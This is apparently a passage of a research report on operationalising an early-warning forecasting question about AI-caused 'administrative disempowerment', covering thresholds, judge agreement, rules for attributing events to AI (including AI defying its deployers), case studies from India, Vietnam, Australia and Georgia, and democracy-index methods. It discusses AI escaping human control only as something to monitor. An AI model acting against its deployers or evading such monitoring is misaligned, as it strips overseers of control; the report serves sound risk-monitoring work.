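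The prompt is already about people's control over their *own* destiny, so the narrowing to individuals happened in the interview and isn't mainly the question writers' fault. In Adcock and Collier's terms, a dispute over that narrowing is about the definition, and better criteria couldn't settle it. McCaslin and colleagues wanted early signs of extinction risk, not a measure of collective control, and a sign doesn't have to resemble what it indicates. Anyone who uses their question to measure disempowerment has to argue that it is a valid measure, which McCaslin and colleagues never needed to do.

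### Uneven thresholds and the either-or rule

McCaslin and colleagues give a real figure beside most of the criteria to help forecasters judge the scale. The shares and ratios in the next table were calculated for this report by dividing those figures by the thresholds, using rounded populations of 67 million for the United Kingdom and 323 million for the United States, and a Chinese GDP of about $18 trillion.

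| Criterion | Reference figure | As a share | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets, by people | Nearly 800,000 accounts that UK banks froze in 2019/20 | 1.2%, if each account is one person | About 1.2 times |
| Assets, by value | Over $5 billion that Chinese banks froze in 2022 | 0.03% of GDP | About an eighteenth |
| Voting | US citizens who have lost the vote through a felony conviction | 2.5% | Half |
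| Movement | 81,000 people on the US No Fly List in 2016 | 0.025% | About a hundred-and-twentieth |
| Internet access | None | – | – |
| Housing or employment | People on US sex offender registries | 0.2% | A twenty-fifth |

The British figure is a problem for this criterion. The banks froze those accounts for reasons linked to possible financial crime, and if each account belonged to a different person, ordinary crime control had already passed the 1 per cent threshold for scale. The number of people was probably lower, because some customers have several accounts and some accounts belong to companies. The freezes would also have to last a year, and the total would reach 1 per cent only if more than four in five of them did. Still, a country could plausibly meet the criterion if its banks froze accounts much as before but took longer over each case and left the freezing to AI software.

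By contrast, the No Fly List would have to grow from 81,000 people to almost ten million, even if everyone on it lived in the United States. A travel ban on that scale would drastically change how the country treats its residents, but it would be counted as the same "yes" as delays in a fraud department.

Distance from ordinary practice is not the same as severity. It would be reasonable to set lower thresholds for restrictions that do each person more harm. Multiplying each minimum share by its minimum duration shows whether the thresholds follow that pattern. Per hundred people, the minimum is 12 person-months for frozen assets (1 × 12), 9 for movement (3 × 3), 30 for internet access (10 × 3) and 60 for housing or employment (5 × 12). If harm adds up over people and months, and each minimum represents the same total harm, these thresholds imply weights that few people would choose deliberately.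 A month under a travel ban would be a third worse than a month without one's savings, and more than six times as bad as a month's exclusion from a type of job.

The uneven thresholds would matter less if a yes required several events. McCaslin and colleagues explain that "and" is useful for combining weak signals into a stronger one, while "or" suits a signal that is strong by itself but would miss too many relevant cases. The expert's prompt joined the lockout and the insufficient response with "and". The writers removed that "and" and joined the different lockouts with "or", which is worthwhile only if each lockout is a strong signal by itself.

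With an either-or rule, the easiest condition dominates. Suppose one of the six rows has a 10 per cent chance of coming true and each of the others has 1 per cent, all independently. Then the chance of a yes is

1 − 0.90 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 14 per cent,

and in about seven out of ten of those cases the easy condition is among those that came true. A forecaster who hears only that the answer was yes should mostly conclude that the easy thing happened.

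The risk of a false alarm also accumulates, because the question covers every country for several years. Suppose there are 5,000 combinations of country, year and condition, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance that a software fault or an ordinary law satisfies the criteria by accident. The chance of at least one accidental yes is then 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate, but a rule that is very unlikely to produce a false alarm in any one country can still have a substantial chance of producing one somewhere in the world.

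Restrictions that fall just short of their thresholds do not count, even in combination. AI systems in one country could block 4 per cent of voters, ban 3 per cent of residents from travelling, cut 9 per cent of people off from the internet and keep 5 per cent of citizens out of certain jobs, and the answer would still be no. Most people would find that country more alarming than one with a single restriction just over its threshold.

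An obvious fix is to require any two of the events to happen in the same country. The institute used a similar rule in a question about progress in understanding how AI models work, which requires two of three developments. With the invented probabilities above, this rule would cut the chance of a yes from 14 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, and the question writers would have rejected the question as too predictable. That calculation assumes the events are independent, which is wrong in the case that matters most. If AI systems had taken control of a country's administration, several restrictions would probably appear together, whereas two unrelated accidents seldom would. The two-event rule would therefore make a yes more trustworthy for someone monitoring disempowerment, although it makes the question less useful to a forecaster who wants an uncertain outcome.

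### Whether two judges would agree

McCaslin and colleagues wanted questions so specific that nobody could later dispute whether an event counts. Percentages and months help, but a percentage is only as precise as the description of what it measures, and several of the descriptions are loose.

Judges may disagree about what counts as a "non-trivial fraction" of someone's assets. If a bank's software blocks a customer's savings account, which holds a tenth of her money, one judge may call that non-trivial because it is her emergency fund, while another may require at least half. Across a country, that difference could move the share of people counted from well below 1 per cent to well above it.

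The words "parts or functions of the internet" leave even more room for disagreement. A mobile network might use an AI filter to block lawful adult websites for every customer who doesn't switch it off. A judge who reads the words literally would say the filter restricts access to lawful parts of the internet, so the whole question would resolve positively if the filter covered more than a tenth of the population for three months. A stricter judge would say that customers who can turn the filter off have kept their access. The two judges would probably also disagree about social networks that use AI to shut out children, or about a messaging service that stops suspected spammers from sending links.

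The scope of the criterion on housing and employment depends on what "legally" means. If it means "by force of law", the criterion covers formal bans like those on registered sex offenders, the reference case. If it means "without breaking the law", the criterion could cover hiring software that turns applicants away from a type of job, and might include millions of people who have never been on a government list.

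A smaller problem is that the assets criterion requires AI systems to have kept people from their money "in a given year" but for "a year or more". A freeze from one June to the next would last long enough but wouldn't fit inside one calendar year. Most judges would probably count it. They would have more trouble with "liberal democratic country", because the question doesn't specify an index for deciding which countries qualify, though the institute used classifications from V-Dem, a research project that rates democracies, in some of its other questions.

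Researchers could test agreement before any of the events occur by giving two judges the same set of written cases. Raw agreement would be misleading if most of the cases were easy. Suppose each judge says yes to 10 cases out of 100, and they agree on 84, of which 82 are noes and two are yeses. Two people who each said yes to 10 cases at random would agree on about 82 cases in total. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

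Tighter wording would raise that number but sometimes make the question less relevant. A writer could replace "non-trivial fraction" with "at least 50 per cent" and limit the internet criterion to people with no connection at all. Judges would then agree more often, but the question would not count a case in which an AI system cut people off from every news site and left the rest of the internet accessible. *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes a general trade-off between rigour and relevance in forecasting, and recommends a mixed portfolio of questions. For disempowerment, that could mean pairing a strict count with a looser question that a panel decides.

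### The public versions

McCaslin and colleagues posted the question publicly in August 2024 on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probability estimates. They also posted it on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly trade with play money. Its title in the study was "Administrative disempowerment warning shot", but on both sites it became "Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?" The new title left out "warning shot" and so described the event as disempowerment itself, although the expert had offered it as an early warning of disempowerment.

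Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* keeps all five criteria and their thresholds, and describes them as only slightly edited. One edit requires "credible sources" to report the event. This gives judges a practical source of evidence, but it also makes the answer depend on press freedom, because the question could resolve to "no" if a government successfully hid its blacklists.

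Another edit removes the rule that AI systems freezing assets must operate domestically. A foreign state's use of AI to freeze a country's bank assets apparently counts under Manifold's wording but wouldn't have under the study's. The edit makes the criterion more like the others, which never had such a rule, but forecasts from the study and the market no longer refer to exactly the same events. The deadline is also ambiguous because the title has "before 2030" and the text has "by 2030", which some readers will take to include 2030 itself.

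The Manifold text also omits the expert's prompt, so traders can't see that the idea involved an insufficient response, or use the prompt to decide how broadly to read "parts or functions".

Few people have forecast on either version. On Metaculus, 16 forecasters produced a community prediction of 7.9 per cent, with a range from 3 to 23 per cent. Manifold showed 34 per cent, apparently from five traders. In the original study, eight superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) put the chance at 16 per cent on average.

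With so few people involved, these numbers could just as easily reflect a couple of individuals' habits, or different readings of the text, as disagreement about how dangerous AI will be by 2030. Of two people with identical views about AI, one who thinks a default content filter counts should give a probability near 100 per cent, while one who requires a total loss of internet access might give 2 per cent.

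The market's only commenter objected that the criteria "seem pretty far away" from what most people would take administrative disempowerment to mean. The commenter was thinking of something more like AI taking over a national government through manipulation, blackmail, wealth or deadly force. This isn't quite fair to the original question, because the expert had described a warning shot in one administrative domain, and a takeover would be far past the point of warning. But the objection applies well to the public title. A trader who saw only that title and a "yes" resolution would reasonably think that an AI system had taken over part of a government, when the market might have resolved that way because a bank took a year to unfreeze accounts.

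## Deciding when an event counts as the work of AI

The *attribution clause* of an operationalization determines when AI is responsible for an event. For example, if a bank takes a year to unfreeze a million accounts, the administrative disempowerment question resolves positively only if AI systems kept the customers from their money. Applying the clause is a separate measurement problem from counting people. Two judges could agree that exactly a million customers lost access, but one might report a million because the bank's software froze the accounts, while the other reports zero because a manager bought the software and chose its settings.

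### Four possible rules

Imagine a bank that freezes 1,000 accounts in a month. Its AI program scores every customer for fraud risk. Staff open 700 of the files it flags and freeze those accounts themselves, while the program freezes the other 300 overnight without staff review. The bank's old checks, which used no AI, would have caught 400 of the same customers. Ten of the accounts belong to charities that the bank had told the program to leave alone.

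| Rule | AI is responsible if | Freezes counted |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone used AI anywhere in the process | 1,000 |
| No review | AI made the decision and no human reviewed it | 300 |
| But-for | The event would not have happened without AI | 600 |
| Defiance | AI acted against the wishes of those who deployed it | 10 |

The use rule is the easiest to apply, because a judge only has to establish that the bank had the program. It is also the least discriminating, because once every bank scores its customers with AI, every freeze in the country counts as the work of AI, including those that a human investigator spent a week on.

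The no-review rule is closest to what most people mean by a machine deciding something, but under it a signature is enough to count as review. The bank could cut the count from 300 to zero by having a clerk approve the overnight list each morning, whether or not the clerk reads it. A serious version of the rule would need to test the review. For instance, an auditor could add a hundred flags known to be wrong to the clerk's pile and count how many the clerk rejects.

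The but-for rule, which comes from negligence law, requires a judge to work out what would have happened without AI. The alternative could be the old checks, a larger fraud department or nothing at all, and each gives a different number of people who lost access because of AI. The judge must also choose between counting people and comparing totals. Suppose the old checks would have frozen 550 customers, including 150 whom the new program cleared, and the new program froze 1,000. Then 600 people lost access because of AI, but the total rose by only 450. If officials are determined to exclude a group and would have found another way, AI made no difference to whether those people were excluded, even if it carried out every exclusion.

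The defiance rule, which counts events where an AI system acts against its deployer's wishes, most closely matches the fear that AI systems will escape human control. But it has to separate disobedience from malfunction, because a program that misreads a charity's name also acts against its deployer's wishes, through an ordinary error rather than misalignment. The rule also relies on deployers to report what they wanted, and after a scandal they have a strong incentive to claim they wanted something other than what the system did.

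### What "responsible for" permits

Four of the five criteria require AI systems to be "responsible for" the restriction. The phrase can mean causing something, even without deciding to, as when ice is responsible for a car crash. It can also mean being accountable for something, as a manager is for her department. Governments and courts don't generally hold software accountable, so the criteria make sense only if "responsible for" means causing the restriction.

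On that reading, the phrase fits the but-for rule best. It also covers most events that count under the no-review and defiance rules, because a system that decides alone or disobeys has usually caused the result. It probably excludes the widest version of the use rule, since nobody would call a word processor responsible for the letter that closed an account. But no clear line separates a word processor from a fraud score, and a judge who accepts any substantial contribution will count nearly as many events as the use rule does.

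The wording for assets differs in requiring that AI systems themselves "prevented" people from accessing their money. A program that only carries out a manager's order to freeze an account would still meet this requirement, though it seems stricter. The requirement that an entity in the country "deployed or contracted" the system specifies whose system it must be, but doesn't specify who must have made the decision.

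McCaslin and colleagues used narrower wording elsewhere in the same set of questions. Their definition of human extinction by AI requires AI to be "a proximate cause", a legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to carry liability. Lawyers often treat a free human decision as breaking the chain of causation. One test in a question about corporate purchasing requires AI systems to complete purchases "without direct human involvement", which is close to the no-review rule. The question on AI-related deaths counts only those that no human in nominal control intended, which is close to the defiance rule. One test in a question on nuclear weapons is met if a current or former official says an AI system caused an incident, so the judge doesn't have to work out the cause.

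The administrative question has none of these limits. Its reference figures also support a broad reading, because British account freezes, the US No Fly List and the loss of the vote after a felony conviction are all restrictions that people ordered. The figures are included to show scale, but a judge who used them as guidance would have no reason to think that a human order disqualifies an event.

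### The voter roll in West Bengal

The best-documented case comes from India, where the Election Commission began revising the country's voter rolls in mid-2025. Officials went house to house looking for voters who had died or moved. The Commission then introduced software that compared voters' details with rolls from two decades earlier. In December 2025 the software flagged 13.1 million people in the state of West Bengal, or 17 per cent of its voters, according to the Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists.

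The software flagged a voter if:

- more than six voters claimed a link to the same person on the old roll;
- the age gap between voter and parent was outside the range of 15 to 45 years;
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older than the voter;
- a relative's name didn't match the old entry;
- the voter's gender didn't fit the name.

A spreadsheet could apply most of these tests, so it isn't obvious that this was AI. Earlier, the Commission had used other, more sophisticated programs to digitise the old records, most of which were on paper and in Bengali, and to convert the names into English letters. Members of the Oraon community often spell their surname Xalxo, for example, but the software rendered the Bengali spelling as "Khalkho" and reported a mismatch. Mohan (2026), in *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness*, calls the system an "AI-based algorithm",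 and BBC's *Political turmoil in Indian border state as nine million lose voting rights* calls it "a new, AI-driven process". Under a strict definition, reading the old documents could count as AI while testing ages would not.

The Commission says that software only flags people and an officer decides. *Who decides who stays on the electoral roll?* (Ranjan, 2026) explains that a flag has no legal force by itself, because the law gives the decision to the registration officer for each constituency. The Commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that officers signed each summons after considering it. But two officers told the Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 summonses a day. If four people shared 4,000 of them over eight hours, each summons got less than half a minute. A senior election official, asked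 whether this amounted to officers applying their minds, replied, "that is a question of degree, I suppose."

A summons did not itself remove anyone from the roll, though, and the deletions received much more attention. Judicial officers examined about six million cases. Mohan reports that they found 3.2 million people eligible and left 2.7 million off the roll. The officers rejected more than half of the machine's flags, so they were clearly not just approving them, whether or not they were right to uphold the rest.

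About 9.1 million names, or 12 per cent of the 76 million on West Bengal's electoral roll, were removed before the state election of April 2026. Officials had classified more than six million of these as absent or dead, according to ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore.

The 2.7 million could appeal, but the roll closed on 11 April, and the Supreme Court ruled that people whose appeals were still pending could not vote (International IDEA, *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls*, 2026). By 7 August the tribunals had decided only about 2 per cent of 3.8 million appeals and had restored 91 per cent of the names in the cases they decided, according to Chatterjee, in *West Bengal SIR*. Excluded voters filed 2.2 million of the appeals, and the other 1.6 million objected to somebody else's inclusion (Jain, *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed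 By Excluded Voters*, 2026; a lakh is 100,000). At the pace of those first months, the tribunals would need more than a decade to decide the rest, although the Commission has proposed adding more tribunals. The early cases may have been the clearest, so 91 per cent is a poor guide to how many of the 2.7 million were eligible.

The four rules give very different counts:

- **Use.** Software ran through much of the revision, so a generous judge could count all 9.1 million names, including those of the dead.
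- **But-for.** The count is about 2.7 million people, or 3.6 per cent of the roll. Before the Commission activated the new tests, it had planned to summon only voters who couldn't link themselves or a relative to the old roll. A researcher at the Sabar Institute in Kolkata found no trend across communities in the early deletions, but told Mohan that the new tests fell disproportionately on Muslims, women and other marginalised people. A change in who lost the vote is good evidence that the tests made a difference.
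- **No review.** The count is zero if the decision in question is the deletion, and potentially millions if it is the summons.
- **Defiance.** The count is zero. The Commission chose the tests and apparently kept using the software after the Supreme Court said in February 2026 that its standards were "not based on ground realities".

None of these counts satisfies the voting criterion, which applies only to national elections. But West Bengal is one state in a much larger revision of the electoral rolls. *India poll chief Gyanesh Kumar under pressure over alleged manipulation of electoral rolls* (Sharma, 2026) cites an estimate by political analysts that officials have struck off 130 million names nationwide. That is 13 per cent of about a billion voters, which exceeds the 5 per cent threshold. The next national election is due in 2029, before the question's deadline.

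The figure of 130 million may overstate how many people were prevented from voting, because the Commission says that most of the names belonged to people who had died, moved or registered twice. The headline of Jagran's *SIR का विरोध* (2026) puts the real figure at about 30 million, or 3 per cent, which wouldn't meet the criterion. The number attributable to software is smaller still, and nobody has published it. In the state of Telangana, officials removed 7.3 million names from a list of 33.8 million, and *ECI Software May Delete Six Lakh More Names* (Nizamuddin, 2026) reported in October that software might remove another 600,000. Those 600,000 names are under 2 per cent of the list, while all the removals together would be more than 23 per cent.

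Even applying the use rule requires facts that are hard to get. Mohan wrote in April that it wasn't clear whether the Commission had used the algorithm outside West Bengal. The Reporters' Collective had obtained internal records showing that the software flagged 23.5 million people in Madhya Pradesh, 41 per cent of the voters there. A judge would also have to decide whether India is a liberal democracy. V-Dem, the democracy-rating project, reclassified it as an electoral autocracy in 2021, so a judge who followed V-Dem would ignore the Indian deletions.

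### Closed accounts in Vietnam

The largest freeze appears to be Vietnam's. VNA's *Over 86 mln bank accounts in Vietnam to be terminated* (2025) reported that from 1 September 2025 banks would delete more than 86 million of about 200 million accounts because they had long been inactive or their holders hadn't passed a biometric identity check. The State Bank of Vietnam had ordered the checks to prevent fraud.

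Vietnam has roughly 101 million people, so 1 per cent of the population is about a million. The case passed the thresholds for scale and duration in September 2026 if at least one in 85 of those accounts had a separate owner who then went a year without a non-trivial part of their assets.

That probably didn't happen. Asia Times describes the accounts as dormant, duplicated, unverifiable or opened by people who meant them to stay hidden. VNA's *Nationwide banking data 'cleanup' boosts digital payment security* (2025) reported that banks had checked 120.9 million individual records by August 2025, covering every active account with digital payments. Later restrictions also had a simple remedy. According to VietNamNet, when banks had to suspend online transactions from 1 January 2026 for customers without biometric records, they told those customers to supply the data at a branch.

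Comparing a face with the photograph on an identity card usually relies on machine learning, but many of these accounts closed because nobody had presented a face, not because a program made a wrong decision. A judge applying the use rule might still count the closures, because biometric matching was part of the scheme. Under the no-review rule, there was no AI decision to review. The defiance rule would not count the closures, because the banks did what the State Bank told them to. Under the but-for rule, the answer depends on whether the State Bank would have ordered a check of every customer if clerks had to do it by hand.

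A much smaller Vietnamese figure is closer to what the assets criterion is about. VOV's *SBV cleans 154 million accounts, blocks US$56.9 million in suspicious transactions* reports that the State Bank flagged nearly 300,000 customers for suspected fraud. These were judgements about particular people, so it would matter whether a program or an investigator made them. But the customers are only 0.3 per cent of the population, and the blocked transactions average about $190 per flagged customer. Those transactions total roughly a fortieth of the threshold of 0.5 per cent of GDP.

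### Children in Australia and voters in Georgia

Australia comes closer to a literal "yes". Since December 2025, the law there has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The networks can use AI, among other methods, to estimate a user's age from their face or behaviour. Under-16s are almost a fifth of the population, well above the 10 per cent in the internet criterion, and the restriction lasts for years in most cases. Older users whom the software mistakes for children can usually prove their age another way.

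But a baby hasn't lost access to anything she was using. If a judge counts only 13- to 15-year-olds, whom the networks' own rules used to admit, the share falls to about 4 per cent. Many of those children lost their accounts because of the date of birth they had entered, which can be checked without AI. So the use rule might give a "yes", but the no-review rule would count only children whom age-estimation software excluded automatically. The but-for rule would count fewer still, because parliament could have required identity documents instead, and the defiance rule would count none.

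Little may follow when software flags a voter, as a case in the American state of Georgia shows. *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* (Groves, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an investigator for the State Election Board sent one county spreadsheets of about 220 voters. The spreadsheets came from new software by a retired doctor. Activists had used the doctor's earlier program to challenge registrations. Testing found that the new software had wrongly flagged one voter as dead, another as voting twice and others as living at non-residential addresses. The county's registrars decide whether anyone comes off the roll, so there is nothing to count unless they act on the list. Even if they removed everyone on it, that would affect about one in a million of the country's voting-age citizens.

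| Case | Use | No review | But-for | Defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal, state election | Up to 9.1 million names (12%) | None, if the decision is the deletion | About 2.7 million people (3.6%) | None |
| Vietnam, closed accounts | Up to 86 million accounts; number of people unknown | None | Doubtful | None |
| Vietnam, fraud flags | Up to 300,000 customers (0.3%) | Depends on who checked the flags | Depends on what the checks replaced | None known |
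| Australia, social media | Up to a fifth of the population | Children excluded by software alone | Few | None |
| Georgia, voter list | None unless the county acts | None | None unless the county acts | None |

### Whether anyone would call this losing control to AI

None of these events clearly satisfies a criterion so far. The Australian case is the most likely to qualify, if "responsible for" and "parts or functions of the internet" are both read broadly. That would be a strange result, because an elected parliament passed the law and can repeal it. Pettit's test is whether people can prevent, stop or punish the use of a power over them, and by that test Australians have more control over the system than most people have over their banks.

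India is a better test because the harm is serious and many people blame the software, but their anger is mostly about who was using it. An opposition politician quoted by Newsday called the revision "invisible rigging" and said the motive was to stop people from voting. Sharma describes opposition groups demanding the resignation of the chief election commissioner, who denies manipulating the rolls. Similarly, Human Rights Foundation's *Financial Freedom Report #91* (2025) criticizes Vietnam's national push for compulsory biometric identification.

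Public blame isn't conclusive evidence of who has control, since people can be wrong about it. In West Bengal, local registration officers did lose some control. By law, they could restore a voter once an inquiry had satisfied them. After a change to the Commission's software, they first had to wait for approval from more senior officials, according to the Reporters' Collective. But this moved power to other human officials, not to a machine. People who can still name the person they want to resign haven't yet lost control to a machine, although they may have lost much of it to that person. In Bales's terms, the excluded voters may well have suffered domination by an election authority.

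### False alarms

The Vietnamese and Indian cases are false alarms for different reasons. In Vietnam, the number of accounts is huge but few people seem to have lost anything, and a survey of account holders could show that. In West Bengal, a great many people lost the vote. Better data on them would make the count more accurate, but the count still wouldn't measure control lost to AI, so only the attribution clause protects against a false alarm there.

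Under the use rule, false alarms also become more common as AI spreads. Suppose officials and banks in one country lock 2 per cent of people out of their money every year. If AI handles a tenth of those cases, the count is 0.2 per cent. If it later handles nine-tenths, the count is 1.8 per cent, which is over the threshold, even though the same number of people are locked out. The increase reflects only the adoption of software, which is irrelevant variance of the sort Messick described. A monitor could detect this by counting all exclusions alongside those attributed to AI. If the AI count rises and the total doesn't, machines have probably taken over work that clerks used to do.

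A stricter rule makes a "yes" more trustworthy but causes more misses. How much it helps depends on the ratio between the chance of a "yes" if people are losing collective control to AI and the chance if they aren't. Suppose a forecaster initially puts the chance that such a loss is under way at 5 per cent. This figure and the others in the example are invented.

| | Use rule | Defiance rule |
|---|---|---|
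| Chance of a "yes" if control is being lost | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a "yes" if it isn't | 40% | 0.5% |
| Forecaster's estimate after a "yes" | 7% | 68% |
| Forecaster's estimate after a "no" | 3.4% | 4.1% |

With the use rule, the forecaster learns little from either answer. With the defiance rule, a "yes" is alarming but a "no" is hardly reassuring, because four out of five real losses produce no event. Many of those misses would be cases in which people gradually lost influence while AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted, so the defiance rule underrepresents collective control.

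The no-review and but-for rules fall between the other two, and their results depend heavily on records. In West Bengal, the Commission told the Supreme Court that officers had considered every summons, but journalists' interviews suggested that they hadn't, so a judge's finding would depend on which source the judge relied on. A government could stay below a threshold just by insisting that its officials had read the files. Since no single rule is safe, it would be sensible to publish the count under all four, along with who ordered the restriction, how often reviewers overturned the machine's decisions, and how long an appeal took.

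### The defence that the machinery exists

A defender of the administrative disempowerment question could accept that people ordered the deletions in West Bengal and still count them, because the question was meant only as an early warning. On this view, mass exclusion by software is worth recording even when people order it, because it shows that the machinery for it exists and would work just as well for an AI system, or for a small group using one, as it does for an election commission.

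The details from India give this argument some support. A central software change was enough to take a decision away from the officers legally responsible for it. Ranjan reports that two of India's three election commissioners had raised concerns about the centralisation of the voter database and about how much access state officials had to it. The appeal system couldn't handle all the cases the software had helped create, and the Supreme Court let the election go ahead with millions of disputes unsettled. Anyone who gained control of that software could change who votes in a state election faster than the courts could correct it, and an AI system that ran the software could do the same without having to seize control.

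A weakness of the defence is that the machinery exists before any event and can exist without one. If two countries have identical central databases but only one has carried out a purge, a count of events will show danger only in that country. It would be better to inspect the machinery directly, by finding out which systems can change a person's legal status without a human decision, who can alter their rules, and how many appeals the tribunals can hear in a month. Those facts are available even for countries where no purge has happened.

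The events can also be evidence that people still control AI. As far as anyone knows, the software in West Bengal applied the tests that the Commission gave it. A purge that goes as its planners intended shows that people can still direct such systems, for bad ends as well as good. It may make a future dictatorship more likely without making AI more likely to escape human control, and a forecaster would need separate evidence about the risk of escape.

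The defence also implies that the deletions in West Bengal are a predictor of lost control to AI, rather than a symptom or part of it, because it counts them for what somebody could do later with the same machinery. Counting them therefore requires evidence that places with such events go on to lose control more often than places without them. On this view, it also doesn't matter much whether the software was AI, because a simple database query that strikes off three million people demonstrates nearly the same vulnerability. The measure then becomes one of how easily anyone with access to a country's administrative systems could exclude its citizens, which is well worth measuring but is different from the loss of collective control to AI.

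## Counted events and expert judgement in democracy indices

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether to measure democracy by counting events or by asking experts. As with collective control, people define democracy in different ways and governments have reasons to hide its loss. Researchers building the main democracy indices have therefore faced many of the problems of counting blocked votes, and they have had far more data for testing their solutions.

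### Four observable rules

Adam Przeworski and colleagues devised the best-known measure based on events. A country is a democracy if it satisfies four rules:

- voters elect the legislature;
- voters elect the head of government, directly or through a body they have elected;
- more than one party competes;
- governments that lose elections hand over power.

The rule on handing over power exists because rulers may hold elections that they would cancel if they lost. Coders can't observe that intention, so they have to wait until a government loses and see whether it leaves. In Botswana, one party won every election from independence in 1966 until 2024, when it lost and left office. Before then, coders couldn't tell whether Botswana was a democracy whose voters liked the government or a dictatorship whose rulers had never needed to cheat. Przeworski and colleagues classified such countries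 as dictatorships and accepted that some of these classifications would be wrong.

Counting how often officials refuse an AI system's advice raises a similar difficulty. If they have accepted every recommendation for ten years, the count is zero whether the advice was good or they were unable to refuse it. A cautious monitor could copy Przeworski's rule and treat human control as unproven until people have overruled the system on something important and their decision has stood. This would cause many false alarms at first. But officials don't have to wait for a test as voters in Botswana did, because a ministry can switch the system off for a month and see whether its staff can still do their work.

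### How V-Dem turns opinions into scores

V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, relies much more on judgement. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), it draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts and covers over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories. Research assistants look up facts, such as the share of adults with the right to vote. For attributes that can't be looked up, usually about five experts rate each country independently.

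One question asks how free a country is from political killings. The answers run from 0, where killings are systematic and top leaders typically approve them, to 4, where there are none. The answers in between use words such as "somewhat" and "mostly", which one expert may apply more strictly than another. A plain average of the ratings would then depend on who happened to be on the panel. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe a statistical model that adjusts for this:

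1. Each country has a true level of freedom from political killings in each year, *z*, on a continuous scale.
2. An expert perceives that level with some error, so the perception is *z* + *e*. The typical size of an expert's errors is *σ*, which is small for a reliable expert.
3. Each expert has personal cut-offs, *τ*, between one answer and the next. An expert gives answer *k* if the perception lies between *τ*ₖ₋₁ and *τ*ₖ.
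4. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance of answer *k* is therefore *F*((*τ*ₖ − *z*)/*σ*) − *F*((*τ*ₖ₋₁ − *z*)/*σ*).
5. The model estimates the countries' levels, the experts' cut-offs and the experts' reliability together from all the answers, and gives a range of uncertainty for each score.

Suppose a country's true level is 0.5, and two experts both make normally distributed errors with a *σ* of 0.5. The lenient expert answers 3 for anything between 0.2 and 1.5, and the strict expert answers 2 for anything between −0.4 and 0.8. The formula gives the lenient expert a 70 per cent chance of answering 3 and the strict expert a 69 per cent chance of answering 2. Their answers will probably differ, although they see the country in the same way. Once the model has estimated their cut-offs, it can treat the two answers as evidence for the same level.

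Estimating the model's cut-offs requires experts whose ratings overlap. Most experts rate only one country, which makes comparisons between countries harder. The model also gives less weight to experts whose ratings move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'. This limits the damage from careless experts, but it could reduce the influence of an expert who is the first to notice a new kind of decline.

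Pemstein and colleagues also tried making each year's score depend on the previous year's, which smooths out noise. Every expert had given Germany the lowest rating for political killings during the Holocaust, but the better ratings for the post-war years pulled the Holocaust-era estimates far too high, so the researchers rejected the method. Smoothing could hide a sudden loss of control to AI in the same way, which makes it a risky choice for a measure meant to detect one.

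The model assumes that each expert's cut-offs stay constant over time, so it can't correct the scores if all the experts become stricter at once. If they all tightened their standards in 2016, the model's estimates would show a decline in democracy that year.

### The dispute over democratic decline

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suspected something like this had happened. V-Dem and Freedom House, which also relies on experts, had both reported a decline in democracy since about 2010. Little and Meng looked for the same decline in facts that take little judgement to record. They reasoned that rulers undermine democracy to stay in power, so if more rulers were succeeding, governing parties should be losing fewer elections.

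| Indicator | Little and Meng's result |
|---|---|
| Governing party loses an election | No clear trend since about 2000 |
| Winners' share of presidential votes and legislative seats | Falling, if anything |
| Governing party's time in office, capped at 20 years | Roughly constant |
| Opposition parties are legal and voters have a choice | Index rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stayed stable |
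| Suspended elections, broken term limits and boycotts | Rare, and stable for 20 years |
| Constitutional limits on leaders | Flat or slightly increasing |
| Leaders trying to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, 34 of them successful, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
| Murdered journalists | Falling since about 2008 |

They also averaged twelve variables into an index, leaving out the figures on journalists. After 2000 this index generally kept rising slowly, while the expert scores fell modestly.

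Little and Meng offered two explanations for the gap. The experts may have become harsher, since news about democratic backsliding had multiplied and many experts live in the United States, where people worried about their own democracy. Or rulers may have switched to subtle methods that simple counts miss. Little and Meng doubted that subtler methods could explain the whole gap, because rulers who had got better at hidden cheating should be winning more often or by larger margins. They accepted that democracy might be declining only in ways that take judgement to detect, but thought this an extraordinary claim that needed stronger evidence.

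*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024), a reply by V-Dem scholars, argues that if pessimism among experts were behind the decline, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's index of electoral democracy fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Ratings of free expression and civil society also fell more often than ratings of elections. Experts who had become stricter could have gone back and lowered their old ratings, but since 2019 fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts had changed any rating that feeds into the index, and those who had showed no consistent tendency to lower them.

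These results are good evidence against a mood among experts that affects their ratings of every country equally, but weaker evidence against one that matters mainly where there is already some bad news. Experts might excuse a minor scandal in Denmark but treat a similar one in Hungary as part of a pattern. The lack of revisions may also only mean that busy experts seldom return to old work. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) welcomed the tests but pointed out that none of them directly measured a bias that changes over time.

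Knutsen and colleagues also thought rulers' behaviour had made event counts less reliable. Modern autocrats want to look democratic, so the successful ones avoid acts that are easy to document, such as stuffing ballot boxes. They weaken the press, the courts and civil society instead, and most of Little and Meng's indicators don't cover those.

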